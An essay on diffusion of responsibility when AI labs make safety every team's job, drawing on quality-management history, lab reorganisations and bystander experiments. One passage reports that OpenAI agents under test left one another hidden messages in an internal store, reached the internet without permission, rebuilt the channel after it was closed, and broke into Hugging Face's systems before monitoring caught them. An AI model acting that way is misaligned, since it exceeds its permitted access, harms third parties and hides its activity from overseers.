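# Diffusion of responsibility when AI safety is declared every team's job

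## The two arguments and the terms they depend on

Diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology, is the weakening of each person's sense of duty when others hold the same duty. It bears on how AI companies organise safety work. A frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models) can make safety a shared duty of all its teams, set up a separate safety function (a team whose main job is safety, with its own head and reporting line), or do both. Critics of the shared duty argue that nobody can be held accountable for a duty that everyone holds. Its defenders answer that a separate safety team lets the rest of the company stop thinking about safety. Manufacturers had much the same dispute over product quality in the twentieth century.

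### An odd result nine days before launch

Frontier labs test their models with evaluations, sets of tasks that measure what a model can do and how it behaves. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes evaluations that run throughout training and deployment and inform decisions about training, launch and safeguards. Almost anyone can therefore come across an odd result at almost any point.

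Suppose Dana, an engineer who builds coding tools at an imaginary lab, reruns a safety test nine days before a launch. The model should refuse to help someone break into a computer network, but in 11 of 400 runs it helps. In all 11, the request is in the middle of a long file. The scoring program may have a bug, or the model may have a real weakness that a criminal could find in an afternoon. Somebody would have to spend two or three days reading transcripts to find out which.

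When the duty is shared, Dana posts the result in a channel that sixty colleagues read. The colleague who wrote the test expects the training team to look at the transcripts. The training team thinks the result is a scoring bug, which would make it the test author's problem. A product manager sees the replies and assumes somebody is handling it. Dana has already raised the matter and has a deadline of her own. By launch day the thread has fourteen replies and nobody has opened the transcripts. The channel's one real advantage is that any of the sixty might recognise the fault, perhaps an engineer who fixed something similar in the file-handling code last year and would never have joined a safety team.

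At a lab with a separate safety function, Dana sends the result to the safety team. Its head assigns it to a researcher, who has read most of the transcripts by the following evening. But at such a lab Dana might never have rerun the test, since testing is the safety team's job. If nobody on that team knew that the coding group had just extended the model to handle long files, the team's own version of the test may contain none, and the odd result would not appear.

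### Responsibility, accountability and authority

"Who is responsible?" can mean who should do the work, who takes the blame or who decides. The dispute over shared duties makes little sense unless these meanings are separated. From here on, responsibility means a duty to see that something is done. Accountability means having to answer, with consequences, for whether it was done. Authority means the recognised power to decide, including the power to delay or stop a release.

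Under the shared duty, Dana has only responsibility. She ought to see that someone follows up the result, but she cannot move the launch, and if nobody follows it up, she is one of sixty people who saw it. The head of product has only authority. She can move the launch with a single message, but nobody has made it her duty to read test results, and if the launch goes ahead on time, nobody will ask why she didn't read them. The policy director, who signs the safety document that the lab publishes with each model, has only accountability. If the weakness comes out, he will have to explain it to the board and may lose his job, although he had no part in the testing and no vote on the launch date.

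Hyman Rickover, the US admiral who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, would have disliked this arrangement. Quality Magazine's *Quality Responsibility* quotes him as saying that responsibility "can only reside within a single individual", and that sharing it with others does not diminish a person's own portion. His claim is compatible with diffusion of responsibility, because he was describing what a person owes, while diffusion concerns what a person feels and does. For example, each of the sixty readers of Dana's channel can owe the whole duty but feel about a sixtieth of it.

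The same article gives an example from a machine shop. Walt, a technician, must do his job properly using the process he has been given. If he or the process cannot meet the requirement, he must alert his supervisor, June, who must correct the situation. Each has a different duty, and Walt knows whom to tell, but Dana has nobody in June's role. If a defective part reaches a customer, Walt, June and the chief executive all "share the ultimate responsibility", but Quality Magazine does not specify what any of them would have to answer for, or to whom.

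One common remedy is to name an owner, one person who must answer for a given safety duty. This makes that person accountable, but they have authority only if the company grants it too. An owner without authority is in much the same position as the policy director.

### The case against a shared duty

The critics' argument is a chain of five steps.

1. Many people hold the duty. At Dana's lab, sixty of them see the result.
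2. Each expects someone else to act. Psychologists have studied this most closely as the bystander effect, the finding that a person is often less likely to act when others who could act are present.
3. Measured work comes first. Dana's manager can count the features she ships and the days by which she misses a deadline, but not the break-ins that never happened.
4. Nobody can stop the release. A company that tells its staff that safety is everyone's job has given out responsibility. It has not thereby given anyone authority over the launch date.
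5. Nobody answers afterwards. If the weakness surfaces a month later, sixty people knew about it and none of them had the job of dealing with it.

The step about measured work has some support in OpenAI's statement that safety is often harder to measure than capabilities such as solving mathematics problems, and so harder to optimise. The statement is about training models, so applying it to managing engineers is an inference, though not a far-fetched one.

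A company could break this chain in several places. If it let any engineer pause a launch, for example, the critics would have to rely on the waiting and the deadlines to make their case. But the later steps do damage even if the earlier ones don't happen. Suppose Dana doesn't wait for anybody, spends three evenings reading the transcripts herself and shows that the weakness is real. She still cannot delay the launch, and if the head of product overrules her, nobody has to account for the decision. The critics' objection to how the company is organised could therefore hold even if they are wrong about the psychology.

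People can also fail together without anyone holding back. Quality Magazine describes a photograph of three baseball players looking down at a ball on the grass after all three had gone for it. The same thing would happen in Dana's channel if two colleagues both started on the transcripts and each stopped on seeing that the other had begun. They would need to know which of them was responsible for the transcripts. Urging them to care more would not help, because they already care.

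### The reply from defenders of a shared duty

Defenders begin with the opposite case, a company in which one team holds the duty. They argue that everyone else then takes a narrower view of their own job. Dana, who builds coding tools, treats break-ins as someone else's worry. This is offloading, which means taking less care because one expects another person or team to check. Fewer people then look at the model with safety in mind, and those who do may know the least about how a given part of it works. If the safety team can't see a problem from its position, nobody else is looking for it. Defenders want a strong safety culture, meaning the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats hazards when nobody is enforcing the rules.

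Factories went through something similar. According to *The History of Quality in Industry* (Kolb and Hoover, 2012), managers created inspection departments to keep defective goods from reaching customers, which focused attention more on the finished product than on the process that made it. In the United States after the Second World War, quality control came to mean inspection at the end of the line, and companies were profitable enough to rework whatever the inspectors caught. Meanwhile, Japanese firms had managers at all levels learn the manufacturing process and keep improving it, and their exports came to beat American goods on quality and price.

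The history supports only part of the defenders' chain. Kolb and Hoover attribute much of the early trouble to scientific management, Frederick Taylor's system of cutting jobs into simple repeated steps, which took discretion away from workers and made quality worse. Inspection departments were partly a response to existing bad work. The charge of offloading depends on workers growing careless because an inspector stood further down the line, and nothing in Kolb and Hoover's account shows this. The last step in the chain is better supported, that inspectors who examine finished goods learn little about how the faults got in.

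### Why both arguments can be right

The critics' argument is about colleagues who all hold a duty, while the defenders' is about colleagues who no longer think they hold it. In Dana's case, someone noticed the result under the shared duty, but nobody followed it up. The separate safety team followed up quickly but might miss a problem in the first place. An experiment showing that people wait for one another is therefore not evidence that a team of specialists notices enough, and a blind spot in the safety team would not be evidence that sixty engineers with other deadlines would have done better.

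A company can also have both problems at once. It might have a five-person safety team with no say over launches, so everyone else passes their worries to people who cannot act on them.

The two arguments conflict only about what to do, and only if a company must choose between relying on its specialists and relying on everyone else. Whether it has to choose depends on what it means by "safety is every team's job."

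### What "everyone's job" can mean

In one sense, the phrase means that the lab keeps its safety team and tells all its other staff that they have a duty as well. Dana is supposed to rerun tests and report what she finds, and a safety researcher still picks up the report. The lab can also keep an independent check, a review by people who do not answer to those whose work they review.

In the other sense, the phrase means that the company disbands its safety specialists and passes their work to teams that already have other work. The critics' chain applies fully here, because following up is no longer anyone's main job. Employees can't offload responsibility onto a safety team, but they can still offload it onto one another. The company also loses whatever the specialists knew about testing.

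The wording is the same in both cases, so a reader has to check what happened to the specialists. MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026) reported that Elon Musk replied to critics of his company xAI that safety was everyone's job. Former employees were saying at the time that he had dismantled the safety department, and *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* noted that the company's new organisation chart did not mention a safety team.

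Similar phrases need the same care. OpenAI calls responsibility for advancing safety "a collective effort", but it means an effort by industry, academia, government and the public, not how the company divides the work among its own staff. The word "total" caused similar confusion in quality programmes. Baudin (2011), in *Total all encompassing or involving everybody*, explains that a "total" programme in the United States deals with every issue related to its object, while in Japan it involves everybody. A lab could run a safety programme that was total in the American sense, covering everything from training data to customer support, and staff it entirely with specialists.

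### Aristotle and Feigenbaum

The critics' argument is as old as Aristotle's *Politics*, which attacks Plato's proposal that the guardians of an ideal city hold wives, children and property in common, so that all of them would call the same things "mine". Aristotle replied that "all" is ambiguous, because it can mean each person singly or everyone together. He thought it might be fine, but impracticable, for each citizen to call the same thing "mine" individually, and that calling it "mine" collectively would do nothing for harmony. He then added the objection people remember, that whatever is common to the greatest number "has the least care bestowed upon it". People are readier to neglect a duty that they expect someone else to perform, he wrote, just as many servants in a household are often less use than a few.

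Aristotle offered this as an observation, supported only by his readers' experience of servants. His distinction between "all" and "each" has held up better than the household example. "Safety is everyone's job" can mean that each of the sixty people in Dana's channel owes the whole duty, in which case Dana, the test author and the product manager have each failed. It can also mean that the sixty owe it as a group, in which case the group has failed but no individual member has.

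The version that managers quote comes from manufacturing, and its usual source is the American quality expert Armand Feigenbaum, whose book *Total Quality Control* first appeared in 1951 under another title. *TQM*, an overview of the leading writers on quality, summarises his view that everybody is responsible for quality, from top management to the unskilled worker, and that marketing, finance and purchasing help produce it, along with the production department. He also thought that companies should spend more on preventing failures instead of adding inspectors, as they had usually done.

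But Feigenbaum is also credited with the critics' favourite sentence, that because quality is everybody's job, it may become nobody's job. Quality Magazine gives no book, page or year for it, so it is not certain that he wrote it in the 1950s or in those words. The same idea appears in the old proverb that everybody's business is nobody's business. According to the magazine, people who repeat only the first half of the sentence miss its point, which was to establish accountability. Feigenbaum wanted quality to be actively managed and visible at the highest levels of the company. His interview in IndustryWeek, *Dr. Armand Feigenbaum on Managing for Quality (Part 1)*, supports this reading. In it he complains that quality crusades can be "an abdication of management" which passes managers' responsibilities to their staff. *TQM* reports a similar complaint from Joseph Juran, another of the movement's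 founders, that once top management delegated quality downward, nobody felt responsible for it.

W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who taught quality control to Japanese engineers and managers from 1950, had a more practical objection. In *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (1971), he accepted that quality may be everybody's job but argued that nobody can take part effectively without rules for action. His rules were statistical. A control chart plots measurements from a process against limits that reflect its normal variation, so a production worker can tell when to step in and when to leave the process alone. Similar techniques measure how much of the trouble is management's to fix, which Deming put at 94 per cent, according to Quality Magazine. Dana had no such chart, and nobody at her lab had decided how many bad runs in 400 should delay a launch or who had to be told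 about them.

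## What AI company leaders have said and how they organised the work

In February 2026 Elon Musk gave the shared duty a short public defence while staff were leaving his company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. His rocket company SpaceX had just bought xAI. On 10 and 11 February two of its founders, Yuhuai (Tony) Wu and Jimmy Ba, announced that they were going, which left six of the original twelve. Ba had led research and safety, as Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reported. At least 11 engineers announced their departure in the same week, by the count in Ha (2026), *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?*

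Two former xAI employees spoke anonymously to Hayden Field of The Verge for *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, published on 13 February. One, who had left earlier in the year and feared retaliation, said that xAI had let its safety team go and that little review of its models remained beyond basic filters, such as those for child sexual abuse material. The other said that engineers pushed their work straight into the live product and that for a long time no human reviewed it. This person believed Musk wanted Grok to be "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a kind of censorship. Grok had already generated sexualised images of children, as The Decoder noted in *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

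Two anonymous sources are weak evidence about a whole company. Musk attributed some of the departures to a reorganisation meant to "improve speed of execution", and several of the people who left used money from the SpaceX deal to start companies, so worry about safety can't explain all of them. The claim about missing human review is easier to test, and Musk could have answered it by saying who reviews a new version of Grok before its public release.

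Musk replied when Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, posted some of the quotations on X without comment. Mowshowitz reproduced the reply in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk wrote that safety is everyone's job, in contrast to a "fake department" that has no power and exists to calm people outside the company. He added that neither Tesla nor SpaceX has a safety team, yet Tesla makes the safest car, SpaceX's rocket is the safest, and its Dragon capsule is the one NASA trusts most to fly astronauts.

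The remark about power has some merit, since a safety team that cannot delay a release may do little except reassure the public. But a company can fix that by giving the team authority. If it abolishes the team instead, someone else has to run the tests and have the power to stop a release, and Musk did not say who at xAI had taken over either job. Mowshowitz wondered whether Musk was admitting that xAI's own former safety department had been fake. Either xAI had falsely reassured outsiders or it had lost a department that worked.

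### The comparison with Tesla and SpaceX

If two companies really built cars and rockets without any safety staff, and built them more safely than their rivals, that would be strong evidence against the critics of making safety everyone's job.

Mowshowitz replied that Musk was wrong, because Tesla has an Environmental, Health and Safety team, and SpaceX has a flight safety team, a mission assurance team and many other people who work specifically on safety. The SpaceX example is stronger because flight safety staff work on what Musk was boasting about. At most manufacturers, an environmental, health and safety team looks after factories and the people in them, so Tesla's team contradicts "no safety team" but doesn't show who is responsible for how the car behaves in a crash.

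Mowshowitz asked four chatbots whether Tesla makes the safest car. Gemini, ChatGPT and xAI's own Grok picked Mazda, and Claude picked Volvo. Asking chatbots is a poor way to settle a question about crash data. Mowshowitz himself concluded that Tesla's record is fine but clearly not the best.

The comparison also leaves out the outside organisations that check these products. NASA spent years reviewing Dragon before certifying it for regular crewed flights in 2020. American regulators crash-test cars and can force a recall. A SpaceX engineer who treats safety as part of the job works alongside specialists and for a customer that can refuse to fly. Musk did not name anyone inside or outside xAI with similar authority over Grok.

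In November 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 injuries to SpaceX workers since 2014, most of them previously unknown to the public. At the site near Brownsville, Texas, the injury rate in 2022 was 4.8 per 100 workers, six times the space industry average. Travis Carson, a former worker there, told Reuters that the company left workers to decide for themselves what was safe, and that this meant there was no accountability. Reuters found in 2024 that SpaceX's injury rates had again exceeded the industry average in 2023, and TechCrunch reported in 2025 that the Texas site still compared badly with similar companies.

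The injuries make SpaceX an awkward model for a company without safety staff, though they don't refute what Musk said about Dragon, because injuries on a building site don't measure how safely a rocket flies. SpaceX has its best safety results in crewed flight, where it has specialists and a demanding customer, and its worst in a part of the business where, according to Carson, workers had to look after themselves. Carson is only one former employee, however, and a company building a launch site very quickly might have a high injury rate however it divided the responsibility.

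Mowshowitz agreed with Musk that safety needs to be everyone's job, but he wanted "distributed ownership" in addition to a dedicated team. He listed security, recruiting, testing, compliance and cost control as other things that are in some sense everyone's job. A company that asks all its staff to watch their spending usually still keeps a finance department to add up the figures and catch errors.

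### xAI since February

In March Musk said that xAI, whose organisation he had been defending, "wasn't built right" and that he was rebuilding it from the ground up, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain*. The February chart, on which Field found no safety team, is therefore a poor guide to the company at the end of the year. By March ten of the twelve founders had left, including Ba, and Musk has not publicly said who took over the safety part of Ba's job.

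In a written plan, xAI promises an owner for each risk and a role for outside assessors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody in particular is responsible for safety. The company also once advertised for a *Manager, Safety Operations* in Bastrop, Texas. The advert, now closed, is undated, and the title could refer to moderating posts or preventing workplace accidents as easily as to testing models. In the same advert, xAI describes its structure as flat and expects all employees to be hands-on. People in a flat company can raise a problem with anyone, but when two of them disagree about a launch, it may be unclear who decides.

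### OpenAI's reorganisations, 2024 to 2026

Between May 2024 and August 2026, OpenAI broke up three teams with a safety or mission role, put its remaining safety teams under a research executive, and made a still-disputed change to another team. It has never dismissed its safety staff as a group. The company gave varying reasons for these changes, and no reason for one of them.

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in the same week of May 2024, and Wired reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", quoted in The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken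 'a backseat to shiny products'*. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help the company reach its safety goals. The two accounts are compatible, because Leike was complaining about priorities, and a company can spread its safety researchers across many projects whether or not it values their work highly.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on how ready the company and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Miles Brundage, who led the team, announced its end when he resigned in October 2024. Its economists moved to the company's chief economist, and the other members were to be "distributed among other teams" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI thanked Brundage and supported his decision to leave, but this did not explain why it disbanded the team. About half of OpenAI's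 safety-focused staff had already left by that August, and sources told Fortune that the company had allowed just nine days for safety testing of its GPT-4o model before launch.

**Mission Alignment, February 2026.** OpenAI created this team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam and moved its seven members to other teams about sixteen months later, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist". The company called the reorganisation routine for a fast-moving company. It isn't clear whether OpenAI lost a team that checked models for safety or one that explained the mission to colleagues. Platformer described the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quoted an earlier description by OpenAI in which the team worked to make its systems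 "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values".

On 10 July 2026, Maxwell Zeff reported in Wired that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving after a reorganisation. The safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose job grew from research and alignment to "VP of research and safety". Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems under her. The report drew on a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that OpenAI was training models at a much faster pace, that the time between releases had shrunk greatly and that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever. Wired and Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) both carried a statement in which Chen said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct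 role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

Chen's reasoning is similar to the defenders' complaint about inspectors at the end of the production line. Safety researchers who first see a model two weeks before launch can test it and object to it, but they can do little about how it was made. If they work beside the people training it, they can ask for changes while those changes are still easy to make.

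This arrangement makes safety review somewhat less independent, because reviewers and the people they review may now have the same boss. Glaese now answers for research as well as safety, so a dispute between a safety team and a research team can reach a single executive who has reasons to want both sides to win. She may settle it faster and with a better grasp of the details than two rival executives would have, but people outside her part of the company may never learn of it. Safety is still not a shared duty in Musk's sense, because a named person is responsible for it.

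OpenAI's board has a safety committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, that serves as a check outside this arrangement. Kolter said that 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. He sits on the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. He is not on the company's own board, but he may observe all its meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions, according to Fortune (2025).

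Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. It is fair to ask why the company had to do this again if integration had worked the first time. Chen would presumably answer that the pace of releases had changed in between.

### The dispute over Preparedness

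OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain those risks. In early 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from its competitor Anthropic to lead the team. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

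In mid-August the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks. According to the newspaper, the work continued, but senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for separate subjects such as biological risks and cybersecurity. CTech's summary of the story, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, also quoted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who said that advances in the technology called for "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Coverage of the story also mentioned another reason, that OpenAI was streamlining itself before selling shares to the public.

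OpenAI then denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told reporters. The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for the first version of its story and said it understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. Constantin noted on 18 August, in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

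Both sides agree that the specialists are still at work, that different senior people look after different subjects, and that there has been some restructuring. No published account contradicts Engadget's report about Scandinaro. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job, although Engadget's original story had referred to "staff cuts". The two sides disagree about whether the people who assess catastrophic risks still form a team, and whether anything changed apart from its leadership.

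Whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness depends partly on what "team" means. Preparedness had its own head until the summer, and OpenAI says it now has several subject leads who report to the head of safety. It therefore looks more like part of a larger function than a separate one. The Financial Times can reasonably think that something ended, even though OpenAI can truthfully deny disbanding it.

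Whether one person still looks at all the results together matters more for diffusion of responsibility. Constantin thought that no single team now held "the whole picture". Suppose a new model is fairly good at breaking into computers and fairly good at improving its own code. The cybersecurity and self-improvement leads might each judge the ability they oversee tolerable, while someone who saw both results would be alarmed by the combination. Since all the leads report to Jain, she is the obvious person to notice. But she also runs the rest of the safety work, whereas Scandinaro, before he left, could give catastrophic risks his full attention. OpenAI had also appointed her just a month earlier, and only as interim head of safety systems.

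### A warning that stayed with one team

The reorganisation coincided with an accident in July 2026, when several OpenAI models escaped from the isolated computers on which the company was testing their hacking skills. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Critics linked the two events, and Constantin wrote that the timing was what mattered most.

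OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), makes that link harder to draw and describes a problem close to Dana's. In May, agents (copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own) began leaving one another messages in an internal store of software packages. Late that month an internal team saw an agent use this improvised message board and access the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed off one route of attack, replaced the store and let the tests resume. The leaders who handled the crash didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the message board. Three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise the alarm until 19 July.

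The team saw the first signs more than a month before Wired reported the new reporting lines. OpenAI still had a head of safety systems and a head of Preparedness, but having them did not ensure that the warning reached the people who needed it. The event therefore isn't evidence that breaking up safety teams leads to break-ins. It also isn't evidence that integration prevents them, because the new structure was barely in place. Someone noticed the signs, as defenders of shared responsibility would hope, but the information then went no further, as critics would expect. The published account does not establish why. The team may have thought somebody else was dealing with it, or may not have realised what it was looking at.

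OpenAI has responded by promising clearer instructions on when to escalate a concern, which teams must act, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, the staff on call should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which is the kind of rule for action that Deming wanted for factory workers.

### Changes at OpenAI after August

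In the autumn OpenAI announced further changes, mostly to procedures. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk, as used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI called that standard aspirational. A company can naturally ask someone to sign such a document when it is produced, and a person who has signed is easier to hold accountable afterwards than sixty people reading a channel.

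David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, then left the company and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson thinks that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next with too little room for care. He thinks new rules would not be enough because the problem is cultural. He wants AI companies to have backup systems that catch human mistakes, as nuclear power plants and busy airports do.

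Robinson's view gives some support to defenders of a shared duty, who also think culture matters most. But he was a specialist at a company that employed many specialists, and backup systems generally need people whose job is to run them. His experience suggests that a safety staff can produce thorough reports for launch after launch without changing how quickly the rest of the company wants to move. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The News International noted that the company had also recently cancelled a model after tests found safety problems, and had stopped training its most advanced models.

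OpenAI made the most substantial addition on 16 November, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These organisations study or test AI systems, and their assessors don't report to Glaese or Jain. OpenAI sets out procedures for agreeing the scope of the work, settling disputes and publishing the results. The arrangement restores some of the independence lost in the July change. Assessors can report a problem, but reporting one doesn't give them the power to delay a launch.

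The leaders of the safety organisation have kept changing. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, left in July, and so did Achiam, after about five months as chief futurist. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left by mid-August after less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed these exits beside those of several business executives, and one of its sources described the wider departures as the overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Whatever the reasons, turnover is a problem for any company that relies on named owners, because a successor can plausibly say that an earlier decision was somebody else's.

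### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Few heads of other large AI companies have openly supported Musk's phrase. Several of these companies have nevertheless moved safety or ethics specialists into product teams, and explained the move much as OpenAI did.

In October 2022 Microsoft cut its ethics and society team, which had once had about 30 members, to around seven. In a recording of the meeting obtained by Platformer, John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that the work was not going away, but that more of the energy would move into individual product teams and the central group was giving up some of its responsibilities. Microsoft laid off the rest of the team in March 2023. It kept an Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's principles and rules. But a former employee told Platformer that product staff would read the principles and not know how they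 applied, and that the ethics team's job had been to show them.

Microsoft still had specialists who set the rules and product teams that were supposed to follow them, but it had lost the people who worked between the two. Neither side of the argument has much to say about that gap. The company's president, Brad Smith, was more reassuring that May, when he wrote that nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the others as a core part of a broader job. The headcount doesn't show what happens when the two parts of the second group's job conflict, and whether that group makes the company safer depends on this.

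Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most of the members moved to the group that builds generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. A spokesperson said the former members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. Like Chen's plan for OpenAI, this put specialists close to the product, but Meta did not announce an equivalent to Glaese, who has "safety" in her title and the teams reporting to her. Specialists who join a product group one at a time also get that group's manager and deadlines. NPR reported in 2025 that Meta planned to automate most of its product risk reviews.

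In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the research division's responsible AI teams to Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, so that they would be closer to where the models were built. Other responsibility teams moved to a central trust and safety group. Pichai told staff in a memo that the changes would make responsibility and accountability clearer at every level. By then, Google DeepMind had set up a safety and alignment organisation under Anca Dragan and a council on the risks of AGI under its co-founder Shane Legg. Pichai was unusual in treating closeness to the product and clear accountability as two separate things that a company has to arrange. Other companies have tended to announce the first and let people infer the second.

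Anthropic more openly assigns responsibility to a named person. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards for more capable models, provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company appointed co-founder Jared Kaplan to the post in October 2024. It also has dedicated safety research teams, one of which Jan Leike joined soon after leaving OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma, who headed its Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to *One week in AI safety* (2026).

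### The companies compared

The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft are based on those companies' disclosures from 2023 and 2024, and the Anthropic post-holder's name comes from a 2024 announcement. All four companies may have changed their arrangements since. The xAI entry dates from before Musk's rebuilding had got far.

| Company | Who holds the duty | Named people | What outsiders do not know |
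|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Everyone, according to Musk | Musk named nobody. The written plan promises owners for particular risks. | Who reviews a new version of Grok, and whether anyone except Musk can stop it |
| OpenAI | Safety teams inside a joint research and safety organisation, with subject leads for catastrophic risks | Mia Glaese, Saachi Jain, and Zico Kolter at board level | Whether Preparedness still works as one team, and how often Glaese sides with safety against research |
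| Anthropic | Dedicated safety teams, with one officer for the scaling policy | Jared Kaplan | How much of the duty falls on staff outside the safety teams |
| Google DeepMind | A safety and alignment organisation, councils of senior staff, and a central trust and safety group at Google | Anca Dragan, Shane Legg | Which of these bodies prevails when they disagree about a launch |
| Meta | Product and infrastructure groups that took in the former Responsible AI staff | Nobody, in the company's 2023 statement | Who, if anyone, took over the dispersed team's work as a whole |
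| Microsoft | A central office that sets rules, and product teams that apply them | Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer | What part-time safety staff do when a product deadline conflicts with a review |

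## Why each person waits for someone else to act

The critics' argument depends on the claim that someone who shares a duty with others tends to wait for one of them to act. Psychologists began testing this claim after a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death on a residential street in New York in 1964. The New York Times reported that at least 38 people had watched from their apartments without calling the police. Later researchers have questioned that account, as Philpot, Liebst and colleagues note in *Would I Be Helped?* (2019). But the report led the psychologists John Darley of New York University and Bibb Latané of Columbia University to stage emergencies and count who helped.

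### Five steps from noticing to acting

Latané and Darley divided helping into five steps, which EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* sets out. A person must notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, decide that it is up to them to act, know what to do, and do it. A person who stops at any step doesn't help, and an outsider can't tell which step they stopped at.

In Dana's channel, the training team did not get past judging whether the result was serious, and the product manager did not get past deciding whose job it was. An engineer who had muted the channel would not have noticed the message. A new employee might feel responsible but not know where the lab keeps the transcripts. Someone who does know might still keep quiet for fear of delaying a launch over nothing.

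Other people can keep someone from acting at several of these steps. People look at one another to judge whether anything is wrong. If everyone seems calm, each person concludes that there is no problem, although the others may be just as worried and hiding it for the same reason. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Diffusion of responsibility then affects the decision about whose job it is to act. Audience inhibition, the fear of looking foolish in front of others, can stop even a person who has decided that the problem is real and that they ought to act.

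The remedies differ too. Telling people that they are personally responsible does little for someone who believes nothing is wrong. It may also do little for someone who fears ridicule, since that person may already know whose job it is. Training in what to look for would help if the OpenAI team that saw the early signs of the Hugging Face break-in misread them, but not if the team left them for someone else to handle.

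### The smoke-filled room

Latané and Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, either alone or in groups of three. A few minutes later, white smoke began to come through a vent in the wall while the experimenters watched through a one-way mirror. The smoke thickened until it filled the room, according to a textbook from Central New Mexico Community College.

A social psychology textbook from Macmillan describes an experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who sat alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. Only 10 per cent did so when they shared the room with two actors who glanced at the smoke and went back to their forms. When all three people were real students, somebody reported it in just 38 per cent of the groups. That is lower than the rate for one student alone, and much lower than the 98 per cent expected if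 each of the three had independently had a 75 per cent chance of reporting it.

Students who stayed in their seats as smoke entered the room tended to explain afterwards that they had taken it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. They had noticed the smoke but not judged it an emergency, and the people sitting calmly beside them had made the harmless explanation easier to believe. Students in company were also slower to notice the smoke, taking about 20 seconds compared with 5 for those on their own. Diffusion of responsibility is a less natural explanation for their inaction, because everyone in the room was breathing the smoke and had their own reason to get up.

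Worry may be harder to notice in a work channel than in a room. A worried person's face can give them away, but a written message shows only what its author chose to type. Fourteen unhurried replies about a possible scoring bug look like the considered opinion of fourteen people, even if most of them were waiting to see whether anyone else would sound alarmed.

### The seizure over the intercom

The students in the smoky room could see one another, so the experiment mixed all three effects. To isolate diffusion of responsibility in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané needed people who knew that others were present but could not tell what those others were doing.

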